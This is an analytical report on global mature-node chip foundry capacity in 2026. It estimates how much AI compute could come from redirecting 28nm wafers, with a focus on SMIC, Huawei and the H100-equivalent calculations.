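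Mature-node prices have also begun to rise. After the price competition of 2023 to 2025, Chinese foundries eased their discounting and Taiwanese foundries began raising their quotes in early 2026, according to *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue* (Chen, 2026). *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (丰, 2026) lists increases of 10% to 45% at mature-node foundries, including UMC and Nexchip. TSMC has told customers that it will raise its mature-node prices in January 2027, according to *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (TechNode, 2026).

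Some buyers can't get wafers even at the higher prices, or fear they soon won't be able to. DIGITIMES's *成熟製程、後段產能皆吃緊 IC設計業恐「有單沒貨、加價無解」* (2026) describes chip designers worried about having orders but no supply. But the shortage is uneven. 付 and 王 (2026) report in a broker's summary, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, that SMIC sees no basis for raising prices on phone chips and cheaper consumer chips.

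AI is the main reason for the change. AI servers use more electricity than ordinary ones, so demand for power chips has grown while TSMC and Samsung have been cutting 8-inch capacity. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), from the market researcher IDC, attributes the end of the price war to this combination of higher demand and reduced capacity.

### What 2026 says about the dispute

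Ebrahimi was right that Chinese buyers would absorb SMIC's wafers. Chinese customers' share of SMIC's revenue rose from 86.2% to 90.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That share is based on where the customer is located, so it includes chips that leave China inside finished goods.

Chinese suppliers also appear to be taking business from foreign ones. In IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军* (2026), SMIC's Zhao Haijun says that overall demand for computers, industrial equipment, cars and connected devices barely changed in the third quarter. SMIC's revenue from these markets still rose by 18% to 26% in three months, which he attributes partly to customers switching to local suppliers. If he is right, much of that growth came at the expense of foreign chipmakers.

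The predicted fall in prices hasn't happened. The commission expected excess Chinese supply to depress prices, and Ebrahimi expected displaced Western chips to do so, but demand from AI data centres has outweighed both effects so far. This doesn't show that China's fabs were a sound investment, because few of their backers could have counted on an AI boom when they approved the projects. If spending on data centres fell while new fabs were still opening, the spare capacity of 2023 could return quickly.

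Zhao, by contrast, told reporters that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028. As a foundry executive negotiating higher prices, he has an interest in predicting a shortage, but tight supply in late 2026 makes his forecast plausible for the next few quarters.

### How much is left over

SMIC's unused 2.7% amounts to about 30,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or 13,000 12-inch wafers. This is an upper limit, since a fab needs some slack for repairs and trial runs, and SMIC doesn't say which processes have the unused capacity. Hua Hong has none. The amount of spare capacity depends heavily on the year. If SMIC's present capacity were only 85% full, as in mid-2024, it would have room for about 73,000 more 12-inch wafers a month.

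About 10% of capacity on 8-inch lines is idle, but it would help little in making AI chips because the lines' manufacturing processes are too coarse.

Much less is known about the rest of the industry. SMIC and Hua Hong have only about 8% of the world's mature capacity, and there are no comparable figures for most integrated manufacturers. Some integrated manufacturers may have more spare capacity. IDC expects their output to grow by 5% in 2026, compared with 24% for foundries, and European makers of car chips have only recently worked off excess stock. But their lines mostly make analog and power chips, which limits their use for AI chips.

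### What redirected wafers would displace

Redirecting capacity would have a modest direct cost for a foundry. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue was about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, or roughly $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. At that rate, redirecting 100,000 12-inch wafers a month would cost it about $2.7 billion a year in lost sales, which a determined buyer or government could cover.

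The cost to the foundry's customers could be far higher. During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, North American carmakers built 4.3 million fewer vehicles for lack of mature chips, according to the commission. It also cites an estimate that the car industry worldwide lost more than $210 billion of revenue in 2021. Many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars each, but a carmaker can't finish a car without them.

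The commission puts demand in 2022 at 128% of available mature capacity, which left about 22% of demand unmet. If every fab were full, redirecting 22% of the world's mature capacity, or nearly 5 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, would leave the same share of demand unmet.

A much smaller diversion could cause a similar shortage of particular chips, because AI chips would draw mainly on 12-inch lines at 28nm and 40nm. Diverting 500,000 12-inch wafers a month would use only 5% of world mature capacity, but about a fifth of the estimated capacity between 20nm and 45nm.

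Phone and low-end consumer chips would be the easiest to give up, because demand for them is already weak. If SMIC's phone wafers sell at its average price, it makes about 64,000 12-inch wafers a month for phones. The mature-node part of that is probably smaller, because SMIC also makes advanced phone processors, which sell for more. SMIC has already begun using capacity freed by weaker phone orders to make specialty memory and BCD chips, so falling demand for one product doesn't leave a line empty for long.

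Microcontrollers would probably be the first serious loss, since many are made on 20nm to 45nm processes. Makers of consumer goods can often switch to a compatible chip. In the last shortage, the Chinese company GigaDevice won customers with a microcontroller that fitted the same socket as one from STMicroelectronics. Switching is harder for carmakers because they must test and approve each replacement, and an average car contains more than 1,700 mature chips.

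Diverting capacity at SMIC would mostly affect Chinese manufacturers, but it would affect others too. In a US government survey in January 2024, Chinese-owned foundries supplied only 2.8% of the mature chips that manufacturers used, but more than two-thirds of the manufacturers' products contained at least one chip from a foundry in China. A shortage of a few types of chip could therefore delay a wide range of goods.

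AI data centres would also be affected. Each AI processor requires dozens of supporting chips, including power-management chips, sensors and microcontrollers, according to 丰's article. Servers also need management controllers, and some newer systems use photonic chips to move data. TSMC makes both on 12-inch mature lines. Diverting only 28nm and 40nm wafers would not affect most power chips, which use coarser processes, but could leave operators short of controllers. The new AI chips would also need supporting chips, probably more of them for the same computing power, because matching one advanced processor would take many slower ones.

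## Could these fabs make AI chips, or be upgraded to finer processes?

At most a quarter of the world's mature capacity, or 2.4 million 12-inch wafers a month, could run AI chip designs on its existing processes. Preparing a line and a chip for it would usually take one to two years. Some 28nm lines could instead move to 7nm with their current scanners, but each 7nm wafer would take the place of roughly three to six 28nm wafers. China's AI chip companies have so far preferred to compete for SMIC's small supply of 7nm wafers.

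### Which lines could run AI designs

Companies have made AI chips at 28nm. Google's first TPU, an AI processor that entered its data centres in 2015, used a 28nm process. In the same year AMD released Fiji, a 28nm graphics processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that leading AI chips use today.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces Nvidia's data-centre processors back even further, to 90nm in the mid-2000s. An old fab could now make better AI chips than those early products. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic units only in 2016 and tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for AI, in 2017, but a designer could put both on a 28nm chip.

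The table divides the 22 million 8-inch equivalents of mature capacity into three tiers and converts them to 12-inch wafers. The split is approximate because the first row uses 2025 data and the others rely partly on forecasts for 2026.

| Line | World capacity, millions of 12-inch equivalents a month | Share of mature capacity | Use for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-inch, 22nm to 40nm | Up to 2.4 | 25% | Good, if the line has a logic process |
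| 12-inch, 45nm and coarser | About 1.4 | 14% | Possible at 45nm to 90nm, with much weaker chips |
| 8-inch and smaller | About 6.0 | 61% | Almost none |

Both 12-inch rows include some lines that make only power or analog chips. Those lines are no more useful for AI than the 8-inch ones.

On-chip memory takes up much more space in the second tier. AI processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic. One SRAM cell typically occupies about 0.13 square micrometres at 28nm and 0.5 at 65nm. A modest 32 megabytes would take up about 35 square millimetres at 28nm and 134 at 65nm, not counting wiring or control circuits. Arithmetic circuits are similarly larger at 65nm and use more electricity per operation.

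Counting fabs instead of wafers gives a similar result. Of the 810 working fabs to which the OECD could assign a chip type, 244 (30%) can make mature logic. About 60 of these make only mature logic, while roughly 100 can also make both analog and power chips. Mixed fabs can change products to some extent as demand shifts, which suggests that they could also make AI chips. But nobody publishes how much of their equipment is suitable for logic.

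Memory fabs offer little extra. More than 88% of the 79 fabs that can make DRAM or NAND produce no other type of chip.

Two lines at the same node may also be poor substitutes for each other. In an OECD example, a company that needs a second supplier for a 40nm power-management chip would have little use for a 40nm radio process. Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, offers seven process families at 180nm but only three at 45nm. An AI chip designer would have the same problem with a 40nm line set up for display drivers, which has high-voltage transistors but may lack dense SRAM. The figure of 2.4 million wafers is therefore an upper limit, and the true number could be much lower.

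### What a switch requires

To make AI chips, a fab first needs a qualified logic process, meaning transistors, wiring and SRAM cells that it can reproduce reliably on every wafer. A large AI chip might have ten layers of metal wiring, compared with five or six for a simple microcontroller. Each metal layer usually requires two printed layers, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections between metal layers. A line planned around 30 printed layers per wafer could process only three-quarters as many wafers as planned if an AI chip needed 40.

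Designers then need the fab's design kit, a set of files that describes how its transistors behave and how closely circuits can sit together. Because these details differ between foundries, a chip designed for TSMC's 28nm process won't work at SMIC without changes. Designers also need ready-made circuit blocks for the fab's process, such as those that connect the chip to external memory.

Once the design is final, a mask maker produces the masks and the fab runs the first wafers. A common rule of thumb is that each printed layer takes one to one and a half days, so a 40-layer chip would spend six to nine weeks in the fab. Engineers test these wafers, correct the design if necessary, and then look for the defects that ruin chips.

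Foundries rarely publish timetables for this work. The estimates below are rough and assume a large new chip.

| Step | 28nm line that already makes logic | 12-inch line with only specialty processes |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and qualify a logic process | None | 12 to 24 months |
| Prepare the design kit and circuit blocks | 0 to 3 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Design the chip or adapt an existing one | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
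| Make masks and first wafers | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Test and correct the chip | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Raise yield and output | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Total, with some overlap | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 years |

On a line that already makes logic, the last three steps take 9 to 16 months. That fits TrendForce's estimate of nearly a year from final drawings to mass production.

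A foundry that already had a working AI chip design could move much faster. It would need only about two months to process the wafers, plus time for packaging and testing. The speed of a large shift to AI chips would therefore depend heavily on whether a suitable design already existed.

Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC shows how a transfer between foundries can go, although at 7nm. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC struggled to raise its output. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months.

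Huawei also had to change the chip. Its 2025 model, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many reportedly made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which Huawei expected to make mainly at SMIC, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get a workable yield. One version of the 950 was in mass production by early 2026, so the move took about two years. SMIC was still improving its 7nm process during that time, so a transfer to an established 28nm process should be quicker.

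A transfer is even harder if the design also depends on one foundry's advanced packaging because, as the OECD notes, the customer then has to replace both fabrication and packaging at once.

### Moving a 28nm line to 14nm or 7nm

In the second route, the fab keeps its building and many of its tools but installs a finer process. The main difficulty is that a single immersion exposure can't print a half-pitch below about 36nm, while the finest wires in a 7nm process have a half-pitch of about 20nm.

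Multi-patterning closes this gap in two ways. In the first, the fab splits a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches one half, then prints the other half in the spaces left by the first. The two halves must line up to within a few nanometres.

The second method starts with widely spaced lines. The fab coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. This halves the spacing, and repeating the process quarters it. The fab doesn't need a second alignment to space the walls evenly, but it still needs extra masks to cut them into useful lengths.

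TSMC's first 7nm process, which entered production in 2018, used these techniques without any EUV scanners. Patel and colleagues say ASML's 1980-series immersion scanners can make 7nm-class logic and probably finer chips, if the owner accepts low throughput and yield.

Upgrading a fab to 14nm or 7nm would take more than better use of its scanners, because both processes use FinFETs. The fab would need etchers that can carve narrow upright fins, tools that deposit films one atomic layer at a time, machines that grow new crystal on the fins, and more inspection and measuring equipment. Once the line made FinFET logic, the whole facility would count as advanced under US export controls.

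A 14nm process is the easier of the two. Its finest wires have a half-pitch of about 32nm, slightly below the limit for one exposure, so only a few layers need multi-patterning. Making each 14nm wafer might use the capacity that would otherwise make one and a half to two 28nm wafers.

The loss of output is much greater at 7nm. By rough industry figures, a 28nm wafer needs 7 to 10 immersion exposures, and a 7nm wafer made without EUV needs 30 to 40. If scanners limit the fab's output, each 7nm wafer takes the place of three to six 28nm wafers, so a fab that starts 100,000 28nm wafers a month could make about 17,000 to 33,000 at 7nm. Buying more scanners would help, but a 7nm wafer also has about twice as many printed layers in total, so other tools would then limit the fab to about one 7nm wafer for every two 28nm wafers.

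An upgraded fab would make fewer wafers, but they would hold more transistors in total. Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's densest process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while a 28nm process fits roughly 15 million. With 7.5 times the density and a sixth to a third as many wafers, the fab would make 1.3 to 2.5 times as many transistors as before. Poor yield could cancel most or all of that gain, though the 7nm chips would still use much less electricity.

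An upgrade also takes years. SMIC began making 28nm chips in 2015 and 14nm chips in late 2019. Other Chinese fabs could move faster by learning from SMIC and Huawei, and Hua Hong is the first large test of this. It has reportedly started 7nm production (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, citing Nikkei, says Hua Hong is expanding its 28nm and 22nm capacity as it moves towards advanced logic, with technical help from Huawei. TrendForce, citing the same Nikkei report, says central and local governments were pressing chipmakers to expand.

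Hua Hong will probably have only enough capacity for small-scale production at the end of 2026, heise online reports. It is unclear whether the company converted an existing line or equipped a new one. New equipment seems to account for much of China's 7nm growth so far. Huawei's network of fabs alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

### How much 7nm capacity SMIC has

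Estimates of China's 7nm-class capacity differ by a factor of three or more. The lowest comes from Nikkei's sources, as cited in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The highest forecast for late 2026 comes from TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 contributor article that gives no source for most of its numbers. The table also includes two broader figures for comparison.

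| Source | What it covers | 12-inch wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, February 2026 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | Under 20,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| TMTPost, July 2026 | SMIC's N+2 (7nm-class) process | Target of 70,000 at the end of 2026 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing UBS | China, 22/28nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 |
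| OECD, September 2025 | China, fabs able to make logic below 20nm | 173,000 |

UBS's range looks low given the size of SMIC's 28nm sites, so it probably covers less than its description suggests. The OECD's figure is high because it includes 14nm and 16nm production, such as TSMC's in Nanjing, and counts each fab's entire capacity.

TMTPost's article also implies a second, lower total of about 35,000 wafers a month, since it says Huawei gets 15,000, or 43% of the total. That falls between the estimates from Nikkei and from Patel and colleagues. SMIC's capacity in late 2026 is probably between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month.

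SMIC aimed to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. The report also described three plants dedicated to Huawei, whose combined capacity could exceed SMIC's at the time. Huawei denied having plans for its own plants.

Nikkei reported a national target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and Tom's Hardware reported a target of 500,000 by 2030. Converting 28nm lines could not plausibly supply all of this growth. Adding 80,000 wafers a month at 7nm would take 240,000 to 480,000 wafers a month of 28nm capacity, and SMIC's entire capacity across all nodes is equivalent to about 496,000.

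### Yield and die size

Yield estimates for SMIC's 7nm-class process also vary. Morgan Stanley put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 30% in 2025 and expected it to reach 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. TMTPost says SMIC's yield had just passed 50% in 2025 but doesn't name a chip.

The two figures could both be right, because yield depends on die size. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of working dies is roughly

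yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70%. The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

Applying this example to Huawei's AI chips shows why the company shrank them. Yield would be 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies and 35% for the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer would produce about 14 working 910C dies or 50 working 950 dies, so the smaller dies would roughly double the area of working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes the same approach of using smaller dies and advanced packaging to reach reasonable yields.

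28nm has an advantage here because engineers have had more than a decade to remove defects from the process. If its defect density were a fifth of that in Epoch AI's example, about 66% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, so designers could use very large dies to make up for some of the lost transistor density.

SMIC's 7nm-class chips also remain less efficient than foreign ones. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports on a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which found that SMIC's N+3 process had improved density but still left a significant efficiency gap.

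### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The longer Epoch AI report behind that article breaks down Huawei's production by memory type and converts the 2026 figure to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

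| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

These are median estimates, and Epoch AI calls the smuggling figures highly speculative. Still, only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese HBM, which suggests that memory limits Huawei more than logic wafers do.

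The number of wafers Huawei needs supports this conclusion, because even the lowest estimates of SMIC's capacity would cover it. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, making all 1.5 million chips would take about 8,600 wafers a month, or about 11,000 if packaging ruined a fifth of the chips. Patel and colleagues likewise calculated that 20,000 wafers a month would be more than enough for millions of Ascend dies.

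In 2025 they also predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei appears to have exceeded a million by using slower memory in half of its chips. The 950PR, which uses this memory, is designed for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It is less suitable for generating the answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly. A 28nm AI chip could use the same kind of memory but would have the same drawback.

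Huawei admitted in September that it still can't meet demand, while bringing forward the launch of its next training chip, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that the chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027.

### The queue for 7nm wafers

For smaller companies, access to SMIC may be a more immediate problem than memory. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more pressing constraint than chip design. According to TMTPost, Cambricon receives 9% to 11% of N+2 wafers and Alibaba's chip unit 5% to 8%, while start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads compete for what is left.

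Chinese fabs are still gaining AI chip customers. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, is moving production from Samsung to SMIC. MetaX, another Chinese designer, began mass production of its C600 in May 2026 on a process it says is entirely domestic.

TMTPost puts demand for Chinese AI chips in 2026 at 4.2 million and SMIC's maximum supply at 2.6 million. The supply figure looks too low for the article's own wafer numbers. Even at 35,000 wafers a month, 2.6 million chips a year is only about six per wafer. At a 50% yield, one wafer would provide enough of the 910C's large dies for about 20 chips. Phone processors probably take some of the wafers, and memory limits how many chips companies can finish, so a lack of wafers is unlikely to be the only cause of the shortage.

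### Why these companies don't use 28nm

No large Chinese AI chip company appears to have responded to the shortage by moving its main data-centre products to 28nm, even though far more 28nm capacity exists. One reason is that each chip also needs memory, a package, a circuit board and a network connection, and a weaker chip spreads the cost of these over less computing power. HBM is also too scarce to use in slow processors unless the work depends mainly on memory speed.

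Huawei already has to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, and Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 of them in one system. A system that large can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so its performance depends on keeping related work on neighbouring chips. A system of 28nm processors would need several times as many chips for the same peak speed, which would make this problem worse.

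Chips made on older processes also cost more to run because they use more electricity. TSMC's move from 28nm to 16nm let designers cut power use by more than half at the same speed, and 7nm processes are more efficient still.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese AI labs still use Nvidia processors when they can get them, partly because Nvidia's software is better. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run. A company launching a slower 28nm processor would have to persuade customers to adapt their software to it.

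Mature lines are nearly full, so an AI chip company would have to outbid existing customers at 28nm as well. Designing the chip would also take a year or two, and by then SMIC might have much more 7nm capacity.

The queue for 7nm is therefore good evidence that 28nm AI chips are commercially unattractive, even in a shortage. It is weaker evidence about how much computing power 28nm fabs could supply, because these companies are trying to make a profit and most can expect at least some 7nm wafers. A buyer who had no access to 7nm and cared little about cost would choose a process for different reasons.

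Buyers already seem willing to accept weaker products when they have few alternatives. ByteDance reportedly ordered chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a much smaller supplier than Huawei or Cambricon, because Iluvatar had some available. Huawei made a similar compromise by using slower memory in the 950PR.

### Parts for advanced AI packages

Mature fabs can also increase the supply of AI compute by making parts for advanced processors. The clearest example is the silicon interposer that connects a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). UMC made the interposer for AMD's Fiji GPU on a mature line in 2015.

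Demand for these parts is growing with the size of AI packages. Epoch AI reports that TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. The maximum die size is about 850 square millimetres, so a 12-inch wafer has room for at most 15 interposers of the 2026 size or 5 of the 2028 size. Some newer packages use small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, so they need fewer wafers.

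Liang identifies through-silicon vias and deep-trench capacitors as two related markets for mature fabs. The vias are vertical connections that carry signals and power through a die. The capacitors store charge close to the processor and keep its voltage steady.

An interposer wafer can support far more computing power than a wafer of 28nm processors because each interposer is packaged with advanced dies. But extra interposers are useful only if the other parts of the package are available. Huawei is short of HBM, so converting additional mature-node lines to interposers would do little to raise its output in 2026.

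## How much AI compute would the redirected wafers yield?

Redirecting 100,000 12-inch wafers a month to 28nm AI chips could add about 650,000 H100-equivalents a month at peak speed, roughly a fifth of world output in the third quarter of 2026. The usable amount would be closer to 100,000 if the chips had memory as slow as that of Google's first TPU, or 460,000 with faster memory. These are original estimates, calculated from chip specifications and the capacity figures above.

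### The calculation

The monthly output of computing power is

wafers a month × chips per wafer × yield × (peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

The two speeds should be in the same number format, or the nearest available. Epoch AI uses each chip's "dense" 8-bit speed, which is about 2,000 trillion operations a second for the H100. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Dividing by that figure would halve every result below.

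The number of chips on a wafer depends mainly on the area of each chip. A standard approximation, for a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area A, is

chips per wafer = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge, which take up more of the wafer when chips are large. For a 12-inch wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, the formula gives 177 chips of 331 square millimetres or 90 chips of 601. The real counts are slightly lower because a fab leaves gaps for the saw and can't use the outermost rim.

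### Two real 28nm chips

Google's first TPU is the best-documented AI chip made at 28nm. It contains a grid of 65,536 small circuits. Each circuit can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total 700 million times a second. Counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations gives a peak of 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports the same peak.

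Google didn't publish the TPU's exact area, but said it is no more than half that of a 662-square-millimetre Intel server processor. Google's conference slides, also titled *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, list it as under 331 square millimetres. Using 331 gives the fewest chips per wafer, so it makes the estimate slightly cautious.

Nvidia's Tesla M40, launched in 2015, is a general-purpose graphics processor with an area of 601 square millimetres. It peaks at about 7 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations a second and has no faster mode for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

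| | Google's first TPU | Nvidia Tesla M40 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 28nm | 28nm |
| Area, square millimetres | At most 331 | 601 |
| Chips per 12-inch wafer | 177 | 90 |
| Assumed yield | 80% | 70% |
| Working chips per wafer | 142 | 63 |
| Peak operations a second | 92 trillion, 8-bit integer | 7 trillion, 32-bit floating-point |
| H100 peak for comparison | 2,000 trillion, 8-bit | 1,000 trillion, 16-bit |
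| H100-equivalents per wafer | 6.5 | 0.4 |

The yields are assumptions, since neither company published its own. They are slightly lower than the 84% and 73% implied by a defect density one-fifth of that in Epoch AI's example of a 7nm-class phone chip.

The M40's result depends heavily on which of the H100's number formats it is compared against. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations a second, so a wafer of M40s would equal nearly seven H100s. AI developers rarely use the H100 that way, because its specialised circuits for lower-precision numbers are much faster. The table therefore uses the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. Against its 8-bit speed, a wafer of M40s would equal only 0.2 H100s.

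The estimate is similar for another Nvidia chip, the Tesla K80. Google compared its TPU with the K80 rather than the M40's generation, which lacked the error protection Google required for on-chip memory. The K80 card holds two 28nm dies of 561 square millimetres each. Jouppi and colleagues list a peak of 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second per die at the settings Google used. At a 70% yield, a wafer of these dies would provide 0.2 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 at the K80's highest clock speed.

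At an 80% yield, a wafer would provide about 50 H100s, since each die measures 814 square millimetres. A wafer of first-generation TPUs therefore has about an eighth of the peak computing power of a wafer of H100s, and a wafer of M40s has less than a hundredth.

### Why one 28nm wafer can be worth 15 times another

The TPU's advantage comes mostly from doing a single, simpler job. It performs 24 times as many operations per square millimetre as the M40. That gap halves to about 12 when the M40 is compared with the H100's slower 16-bit speed. The TPU's higher yield and smaller losses at the wafer's edge widen it to 15.

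Eight-bit integers need much smaller circuits than floating-point numbers. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplier and uses a sixth of the energy. An 8-bit integer adder takes up 1/38 of the area of a 16-bit floating-point adder. The difference is even larger compared with the M40's 32-bit circuits.

The TPU also uses just 2% of its area for control circuitry, which a general-purpose processor needs more of to run many kinds of program. Data enters the grid from one side and weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, enter from the top. Each circuit passes its result directly to a neighbour, so the chip reads its large on-chip memory less often.

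This specialisation limits what the chip can do. Google built the first TPU for inference, the running of a finished model, and bought graphics processors for training. Training needs numbers with a wider range than 8-bit integers provide. The TPU can also use 16-bit integers, at a quarter of its peak speed, but these are still not floating-point numbers.

A 28nm chip designed for training would fall between the two examples. If 16-bit floating-point multipliers, each six times as large as the originals, filled the TPU's grid, the chip would perform about 15 trillion operations a second, and a wafer would provide roughly 2 H100-equivalents. This is probably an overestimate, because floating-point adders need even more extra space. The 6.5 figure is therefore an estimate for inference only.

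A newer design could also raise the chip's peak performance without improving its average performance much. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that they might have raised the TPU's clock speed by 50% if they had had more than 15 months to design and deploy it. That would lift a wafer's peak to nearly 10 H100-equivalents. But in their model of the chip, the faster clock barely improved average performance, because most programs were waiting for memory. Enlarging the grid fourfold made average performance slightly worse.

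### Current world output of AI chips

The world produced about 3 million H100-equivalents of AI chips a month in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate starts from the last quarter of 2025, when the largest designers shipped 4.5 million, or 1.5 million a month. That total is calculated from Nvidia's shipments of 2.96 million, which were 65.5% of it, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google was second with 976,000, and Huawei shipped 132,000.

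The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Three more quarters of growth at that rate would double the 4.5 million to about 9 million.

Two other figures support this. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If Google's share of the world total was still 22%, the total for the quarter would be slightly over 9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would be less than 4% of Nvidia's shipments, which implies at least 22 million for Nvidia over the year. At Nvidia's earlier share, the world would produce about 34 million in 2026, close to the 33 million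 that 2.5-fold annual growth would give.

Making TPU-type chips on 100,000 wafers a month would add 650,000 H100-equivalents a month to that output, an increase of 22%. The same wafers would add only 44,000, or 1.5%, if they carried M40-type chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. The TPU-type wafers would add that much in under three months.

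These chips' share of world output would shrink quickly while a fab prepared to make them. If world output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, 650,000 a month would be 9% of the total after one year and 3.5% after two. Epoch AI notes some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between product generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

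The peak computing power from 100,000 wafers of TPU-type chips would be a modest share of world output but a large potential increase for China, which is short of advanced chips. It would be nine times Huawei's expected average monthly output in 2026, which is about 73,000 H100-equivalents.

### How much of China's capacity could count

Chinese fabs that can make mature logic have capacity for 4.23 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to the OECD. That equals 1.88 million 12-inch wafers. If all of them carried TPU-type chips, they would provide 12 million H100-equivalents a month, four times current world output.

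That number is an upper limit, too high for a realistic estimate, because it includes 8-inch lines that are too coarse for useful AI chips and the full capacity of fabs that mostly make power or analog chips. If a quarter of it were in fabs that make only mature logic, in line with their share of fabs worldwide, those fabs could process about 470,000 12-inch wafers a month across all nodes.

The earlier estimate of 900,000 12-inch wafers a month between 20nm and 45nm is a better starting point, but it is probably still too high, because SMIC and Hua Hong together have capacity for only 779,000 across all nodes. The true figure could easily be half of 900,000, which would halve the results for China in the table below.

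| 12-inch wafers a month | Share of the 900,000 | TPU-type chips, H100-equivalents a month | Share of world output | M40-type chips, H100-equivalents a month | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1% | 59,000 | 2% | 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 90,000 | 10% | 590,000 | 20% | 40,000 | 1.3% |
| 450,000 | 50% | 2.9 million | 98% | 200,000 | 7% |

The world's peak output is estimated at 3 million H100-equivalents a month, in the third quarter of 2026. Redirecting half of China's capacity could nearly double that if every wafer were used for specialised inference chips, but would add only 7% if the wafers were used for general-purpose chips.

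Even 1%, or 9,000 wafers a month, would give a single buyer a substantial amount of compute. A year of production at that rate would yield about 700,000 H100-equivalents at peak if the wafers were made into TPU-type chips, or 48,000 if they were made into M40-type chips.

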